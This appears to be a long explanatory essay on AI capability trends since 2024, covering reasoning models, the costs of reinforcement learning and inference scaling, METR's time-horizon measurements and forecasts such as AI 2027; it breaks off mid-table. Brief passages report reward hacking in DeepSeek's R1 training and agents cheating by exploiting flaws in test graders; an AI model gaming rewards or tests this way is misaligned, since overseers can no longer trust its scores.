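OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1. Its best-known result came from AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent. Choosing from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent, enough to rank o1 among the country's top 500 students.

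Two charts in the announcement probably mattered more than the scores. One showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model used more computation on each question. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force, such as guessing over and over, can produce a similar line. The essay makes an educated guess that o1 did better than brute force, but the charts supplied little evidence of this.

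In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported these results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The best earlier models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent, and ARC Prize concluded that "all intuition about AI capabilities" needed updating.

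The same report gave reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped. The higher score required 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which ARC Prize later estimated cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a human. The model still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released to the public in April 2025 was a different model.

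R1-Zero followed in January 2025. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. This was the cleanest evidence of the three because it compared the same model before and after practice, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may have differed in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose. The result also contradicted ARC Prize's guess that models like o3 depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts. Practice doesn't account for the whole rise, though, because accuracy jumped late in the run when DeepSeek let the model think for longer by doubling the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens.

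These tests no longer challenge the best models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a much harder successor, was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the standard test set-up, according to ARC Prize's report on the model. Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, have also risen.

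### Why the results shortened timelines

The results came when the gains from scaling up pre-training seemed to be running out. OpenAI had increased the computation used for pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Companies made little further progress this way, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. Reinforcement learning gave companies a second way to use more computation to improve their models, and inference scaling gave them a third.

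Reinforcement learning also added very little to the cost of training at first. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, supposes that it added 1 per cent to the cost of training o1, in which case a tenfold increase for o3 would have added only 10 per cent. A company could therefore do several times more reinforcement learning before its total training cost rose much, and the o1 charts implied that models would keep improving as it did so.

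Many people also hoped that models could get past the limits of human text. A model that learns by imitation has difficulty surpassing the people it imitates, and DeepSeek gave this as a reason for leaving out human solutions. This limit does not apply when a model learns from its own successes. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that played Go far better than any human, and Ord notes that their improvement did not slow as they passed the human level.

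The most ambitious hope was that practice on mathematics and code would make models better at everything else. Wiblin explains that there was a precedent: companies had trained earlier models to follow instructions on a limited range of requests, and the skill had carried over remarkably well to nearly everything users asked for. If reasoning carried over in the same way, companies could train models on problems with known answers and improve their other skills with little extra training, without having to find a way to grade business plans or research proposals.

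### Faster progress on the Epoch index

The best AI models began improving faster in 2024, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts their rate of improvement at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and 6 for non-reasoning models. That pace continued. The index put o1 at 142.7 in December 2024, and Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 14 points a year.

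It is harder to say how much of the acceleration reasoning models caused. The estimated turning point falls five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says only that the two "roughly" coincide. A statistical fit to a small number of leading models cannot date a change precisely, so the gap is not strong evidence against a connection. The comparison of 14 points with 6 seems more direct, but it isn't a controlled experiment. After 2024 the leading companies concentrated their effort on reasoning models, so these also had the newest data and other improvements, which must account for some of the difference.

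The index also does not separate the effects of better training and longer thinking, since either can raise a model's score. Most benchmarks consist of questions that can be marked reliably, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards improves performance on that kind of question. A rising index is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at work that is hard to mark.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration, which the analysis tentatively credited to reasoning models. On those three, two separate straight lines predicted best, ahead of alternatives such as a hyperbola, which gets ever steeper. Up to that point, progress looked as if it had moved to a faster but steady pace.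 An intelligence explosion, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, should instead produce a curve that keeps bending upwards.

### What the gains cost

In October 2025, Ord raised the most detailed doubts about the new training. One was that a model learns little from a long attempt. In pre-training, each token the model predicts gives it up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any feedback, and a simple right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit.

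In the example of eight attempts with two correct, each mark carries at most 0.8 bits, so the whole group provides at most about 6.5. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model must write 80,000 tokens to get those bits. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would have provided about 240,000 bits. The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord estimates that an attempt at the longest tasks models could then manage might take a million tokens, and it would still provide no more than one bit.

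Ord notes that the figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn and don't measure how useful the information is. Knowing whether a proof works may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Trainers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. The success of R1-Zero shows that a few bits of the right kind can improve a model a great deal. But Ord suspects that this kind of training produces narrower gains. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at one game and learned almost nothing that helped with another, and he thinks reasoning models may likewise improve most in the subjects companies choose to train them on.

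His second doubt is about who pays for the improvement. Better training costs money once, while longer thinking costs money every time someone asks a question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he believed it came from. He estimated how much better the reasoning model did at the same answer length, and how much more it gained from writing longer answers.

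| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82 per cent |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63 per cent |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92 per cent |

The division is more useful for working out costs than for explaining causes. As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. The gain required both the training and the longer answers. The table, which covers only one pair of models, shows only that most of the gain disappears if the user won't pay for the extra tokens.

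Ord then used the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts to estimate what companies would gain from more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much computation per question raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, but 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much training to go from 20 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's chart for o3 looked similar. Using a rougher chain of estimates, he concluded that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning.

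Such increases were practical only while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training computation. In July 2025 xAI suggested that it had used as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the computation for the entire training run by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before such easy growth ended. In 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicted that progress on METR's time horizons would probably slow that year or the next as reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending.

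### The replies of 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but argues that he may overstate both how poorly reinforcement learning scales and how long the cost of extra thinking remains a burden. The 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the scale. Training methods also improve. In one much smaller-scale study, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much accuracy as DeepSeek's from the same proportional increase in computation. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it cost almost nothing, so the slopes for o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to later models.

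Reasoning also gets cheaper over time. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath. That December, a later one needed 5 million. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The fall was extreme on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the December 2024 version of o3 at about one nine-thousandth of the cost per puzzle. But Epoch warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so these figures may exaggerate how fast useful work gets cheaper.

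Neither reply shows whether the newest and best models are becoming unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people had been treating two trends as one. Suppose an AI spends $3 on a job for which a human would charge $100, and a later AI spends $30 on a job worth $1,000. Spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 3 per cent as much as the human. Spending could keep rising in this way, because larger jobs are also worth more. If the later AI instead spent $30 on the original $100 job, its price advantage would be shrinking, and that could not continue for long. The essay illustrates the distinction with invented data, so it does not establish which trend was stronger.

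Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research then looked at actual costs in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. The analysis persuaded Wiblin that longer thinking was cheaper than he had believed, because AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3 per cent of a human's. If so, companies could in principle let a model think 30 times as long about an important problem before it cost as much as a person. That would give them a one-time improvement at most, and often a small one, because extra thinking brings diminishing returns.

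The result weakens the claim that progress must soon stop because AI reasoning costs too much. But it comes from one benchmark, and the comparison with humans favours AI because METR timed people who were new to the software they worked on. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. In those cases, the AI's cost would be closer to 30 per cent of the human's than 3 per cent.

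Ord and Woodruff may both be right, because they examined different changes. Ord compared models on the same questions before and after the introduction of reasoning, and found that most of the gain came from thinking longer. Woodruff followed successive models as they took on larger jobs. The original jump could have come mostly from a one-time increase in thinking time even if later progress did not. If Ord's limits were holding back progress as a whole, the Epoch index should also have slowed, but it had not by September 2026. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation for that, though, since companies had also gone back to training larger models from scratch.

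### From checkable problems to other work

The hope of getting past human text has held up fairly well in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture connected with the unit distance problem in geometry. Wiblin reports that it was a general language model and used no mathematical software. It tried one approach after another, ruled most of them out, and kept working on a laborious one that a human mathematician had started and abandoned. No human had written the resulting disproof, but all its ingredients were already in the published literature, and the model combined them through unusual persistence. OpenAI did not reveal how much computation it had used or how many other problems it had tried.

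The skill that reasoning models gained in training carried over to other kinds of work much less than people had hoped, and there were early signs of this. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero was limited at writing and answering general questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning. OpenAI found that people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some tasks that depended on ordinary language.

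DeepSeek's attempt to fix these faults shows why it is harder to train models on work other than mathematics and code. No program can check whether an essay is good. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, on 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its existing models had judged, and used the new network's scores as rewards. But a model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, a problem known as *reward hacking*. DeepSeek found that too much training on these scores led to reward hacking, so it used them in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It did not use such networks for mathematics and code, where programs could check the answers and training could continue for thousands of steps.

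Wiblin bases his account of the weak carry-over in 2025 on how the models performed and on conversations with people in the industry, and quotes no experiment that measured it. A senior employee of one AI company told him that the disappointment had lengthened his timelines, because he had seen carry-over as a possible route to very rapid progress and now considered that route ruled out.

Agents improved anyway, because companies trained them directly on agent tasks. Software again made this easy, because a model can read and change a project's files, run the program and try again, and a set of tests can then check the result. The method is the same as for mathematics problems, except that the model produces a long series of actions instead of a written solution. Wiblin says that coding agents were the companies' highest priority, and he attributes the success of Claude Opus 4.5 to this kind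 of training rather than to general skill learned from mathematics. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to confirm his account.

Small gains in reliability at each step also make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

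On other work, models do better when the task is clearly defined. OpenAI's GDPval test uses well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models outperformed human professionals on about 40 per cent of them. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5 per cent of the time, though by then the graders were AI systems. Models did far worse on AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. Fable 5 scored highest but met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of tasks. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

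These scores show that models improved at loosely defined work, but not why. Companies may have trained on similar tasks, and larger models tend to be better at most things. A direct test would be to train a model only on checkable problems and measure how much it improved at the others. The companies may well have done this, but Wiblin knew of no published result by July 2026, and he thought outsiders still knew very little about the size of the effect.

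In AI research, a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster or a model scores higher, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If little skill carries over from the quickly checked work to the rest, companies could have an automated coder for years before they have a superhuman AI researcher, which also needs research taste. If a lot carries over, more training on mathematics and code might be enough to produce both.

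## Measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

As companies trained agents on whole software projects, forecasters wanted to know how large a project an agent could finish alone. Ordinary benchmarks are little help because scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, and the best models soon reach the top of most tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale, the time a skilled person needs for each task. METR has updated their chart ever since, and many forecasts of short timelines extend its trend line.

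### How METR finds a time horizon

METR started with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes, and a third, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

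Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. To measure task length, METR used the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that suits numbers of very different sizes. For 21 tasks it had no human times and relied on its researchers' estimates. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

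Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds:

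p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Two published figures are enough to recover the whole curve for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5, and the curve gives these predictions:

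| Human time for the task | Predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80 per cent |
| 1 hour | 71 per cent |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50 per cent |
| 8 hours | 43 per cent |
| 24 hours | 28 per cent |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a five-hour horizon fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes more than a quarter of day-long ones. If the same curve held at the extremes, the horizon for 99 per cent success would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

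The 50 per cent figure is also an average across tasks, and a model may consistently complete some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must explain most of that variation.

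The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A thousand-hour task in METR's sense is connected work rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems. An example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

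### The results so far

The horizon has grown from seconds to days in seven years. Most of the figures below are METR's estimates, rounded by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
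| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts to find out what had improved. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. o1 more often gave up too soon, in half its failures, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

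Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Since then people have quoted several faster rates:

| Doubling time | Models and tasks |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, METR's original tasks |
| 143 days | Models of 2024, original tasks |
| About 70 days | Late 2023 to 2024, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to well-known public software) |
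| 89 days | Models since 2024, METR's revised tasks, January 2026 |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | METR's update of November 2026 |

Much of the disagreement is about where to start the trend line. A line that starts in 2019 averages the slow early years with the faster ones since 2024. A shorter period reflects the current pace better, but it includes few models, so one unusually good or bad result can noticeably change the slope.

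Time-horizon estimates also depend on the tasks used. METR (2026) replaced its original collection with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, although the model had not changed. When a revision raises the newest models' horizons more than those of older models, the trend gets steeper. METR then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so the 89-day figure from January is slightly out of date. The very fast rate on SWE-bench Verified may come from its human times, which are guesses at how long people who already know the software would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these guesses are especially low for the easier repairs, which would make early models look worse than they were and exaggerate later progress.

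### Extending the line to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Later results suggest an earlier date. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in early 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

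These dates assume that 12 hours was the right starting point, but METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of starting point changes the answer about as much as the choice of doubling time:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
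| 7 months | January 2029 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, helps narrow the range. In that time, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 24 hours at the slowest of the three rates, 40 at the middle rate and about 63 at the fastest. Astra's horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, best fits the middle rate, and every date in the right-hand column now looks too early. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would reach a month in about April 2027. The comparison between the two models is rough because METR changed its tasks between the measurements.

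Requiring 80 per cent success makes the date most of a year later. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of about four hours at that level. Reaching 167 hours would take 5.4 doublings, which at four months each would end around the beginning of 2028.

### How *AI 2027* got a date from the trend

An AI with an even chance of finishing a month-long job is not yet an automated coder. To predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* extended METR's trend for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Its forecasters chose the length of task that AI would have to handle before it could do a company's coding, which they thought might be far longer than a month, and worked out when the trend would reach it. They then added time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and adjusted the pace of progress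 for AI's own help with research.

The crucial choice was the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave substantial weight to growth that was faster than exponential, in which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months.

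There are two reasons to think the length of tasks AI can complete could grow faster than exponentially. First, a good software engineer can keep working on a project for as long as it lasts. An AI that could do the same would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. Second, longer tasks may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires planning, checking and recovering from mistakes.

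The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the model at length in June 2025, objecting that the forecasters had little evidence for this curve, that it fitted METR's past results poorly, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of where the horizon started. The formula above supports the last objection. If the first doubling takes four months and the goal is 167 hours, AI gets there in 25 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes and in 35 months from one second. Starting with a horizon 900 times shorter adds only ten months, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would add more than three years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

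Lifland, replying for the forecasters, accepted some of the criticism and revised the model, which then gave somewhat later dates, but he defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. The argument about unlimited projects shows that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is ever to match human engineers on work of any length, but not that this change had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would be a tenth shorter than the last.

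METR's results haven't supported the steeper curve so far. Exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has shortened since 2019, but it was 89 days in January 2026 and about 110 in November, so the latest figures don't show continuing acceleration. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the original forecast's fast scenario had AI completing software tasks that take months by about now. METR's figure is only about a week, even at the easier standard of 50 per cent success.

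### Few long tasks and imperfect human times

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original results took people eight hours or less. The best models were becoming able to complete even the hardest of these. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several, which is why the upper end of its confidence interval was so high. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

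Making longer tasks is slow and expensive. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added still longer tasks in November, again with estimated human times. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends heavily on judgements about how long people would have taken.

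The measured times also have two faults, which bias them in opposite directions. METR drops unsuccessful human attempts, and on all but the shortest tasks only 286 of 558 succeeded. The people who gave up might have needed the longest, so dropping them probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the people METR hired were new to the code, which makes tasks look longer than they would be for someone who knew it. On repairs to METR's own internal software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

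In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the human testers as well as the tasks. He calls the sample of testers very small and biased towards METR's own peers, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

If the human times are all too long by the same factor, though, the line moves down without changing its slope. Dividing every horizon by ten means any target takes 3.3 more doublings to reach, or about 13 months at the four-month pace. That error is serious for a forecast of superhuman AI next year but minor for one about the next decade. Only a factor that grew over time would undermine the extrapolation altogether.

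Cheating could produce an error that grows as models improve, because agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the marking program, and more capable agents may find more such flaws. METR uses language models and keyword lists to search transcripts for signs of cheating. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and agree on any changes to the scores. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is.

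### Clean tasks and messy ones

The most important doubt is whether progress on METR's tasks is good evidence of progress on ordinary work. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. Witkin lists features of real jobs that they mostly lack, such as other people to deal with, scarce resources, and mistakes that cannot be undone. METR itself had already pointed out these differences.

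Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence that messiness shortens the tasks models can complete without slowing the growth in their length. But even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison covers only the tidy end of real work. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole and not just whether it passed the tests.

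METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but were much longer in some fields than in others. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single number can describe AI's general ability. Much of the data was also weaker than in the software study. METR has also found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding is similarly limited because, as Rodriguez notes, it concerns easily measured tasks.

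Models have done much worse in tests of less clearly defined work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, horizons on the checkable tasks were still growing exponentially. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the same month, tested six models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff needed done. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

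The AI-run businesses are harder to place on METR's scale. In the vending-machine simulation Vending-Bench 2, the best models ended with about a sixth of a good human player's estimated total, and the Stockholm café stayed open while its AI manager spent most of the money. Neither result means that AI has a horizon of months, because running a shop consists largely of short jobs that a person could do separately. The hard part is keeping those jobs consistent, for instance by remembering, before ordering eggs, that the kitchen cannot cook them. A pass-or-fail test would also not distinguish a business that survives from one that does well.

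METR has tried another measure that doesn't need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and that most of that time went on ideas that failed.

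Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The top figure would pay for about 22 hours of human work at the same wage, although METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The contest suits AI in one way, because a clock measures every improvement, but the volunteers had already used up the easy ideas. The models tested were also older than GPT-6 Astra.

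### What agents manage inside AI companies

Naam's main evidence comes from work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI agents. He calculates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

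The longer horizons in this comparison are estimates, not METR measurements. They use a rule of thumb that Naam credits to others: among the models METR had tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with about every five points on the Epoch index. METR's contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If the times in OpenAI's records are those of its own researchers, that difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Clean tasks could plausibly explain the rest. The size of the gap is less surprising given METR's earlier warning that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

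His other claim, that the gap at 80 per cent success is widening, is more damaging to the forecasts. It can be checked using OpenAI's own figures, which the company published in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. The two rates for each month determine a curve of the kind METR uses, if the typical task in each group is assumed to fall in the middle of that group's range of lengths.

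| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Implied horizon at 50 per cent | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80 per cent | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon would have taken about a year and a half to double. Naam is right that progress at 80 per cent was slow, but the same records show rapid progress at 50 per cent. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. The 80 per cent figures are less certain, because such a curve fits any two points perfectly and these figures extend it well below the shortest tasks in the table.

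Whether an agent completes a task seems to depend at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. An agent that is bad at one kind of work will fail at short examples of it too, and these failures hold down its 80 per cent horizon even as it improves at everything else.

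OpenAI also cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This could bias the figures either way. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. Researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

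In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report under the same main title, said that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, however, its agents were completing only about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to the same records. Both statements can be true, since the definition of an intern includes no success rate.

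Naam's two claims imply very different dates. If the gap stays at 33-fold, AI would reach each level on real work about a year and a half later than on METR's tasks, the time five doublings take at METR's latest rate. A gap that keeps widening would delay the forecasts much longer, but seven months of records from one company are too few to establish that it will. An agent can also be useful without succeeding 80 per cent of the time. One that fails at half its two-hour tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if a failure takes five minutes to spot, but none if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

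## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

An agent that saves a researcher a few hours doesn't necessarily make the company's next model arrive any sooner. To learn whether it does, outsiders depend mostly on data from the companies themselves. Anthropic has released the most, and its numbers for 2026 look at first as if they described several different companies:

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic |
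|---|---|
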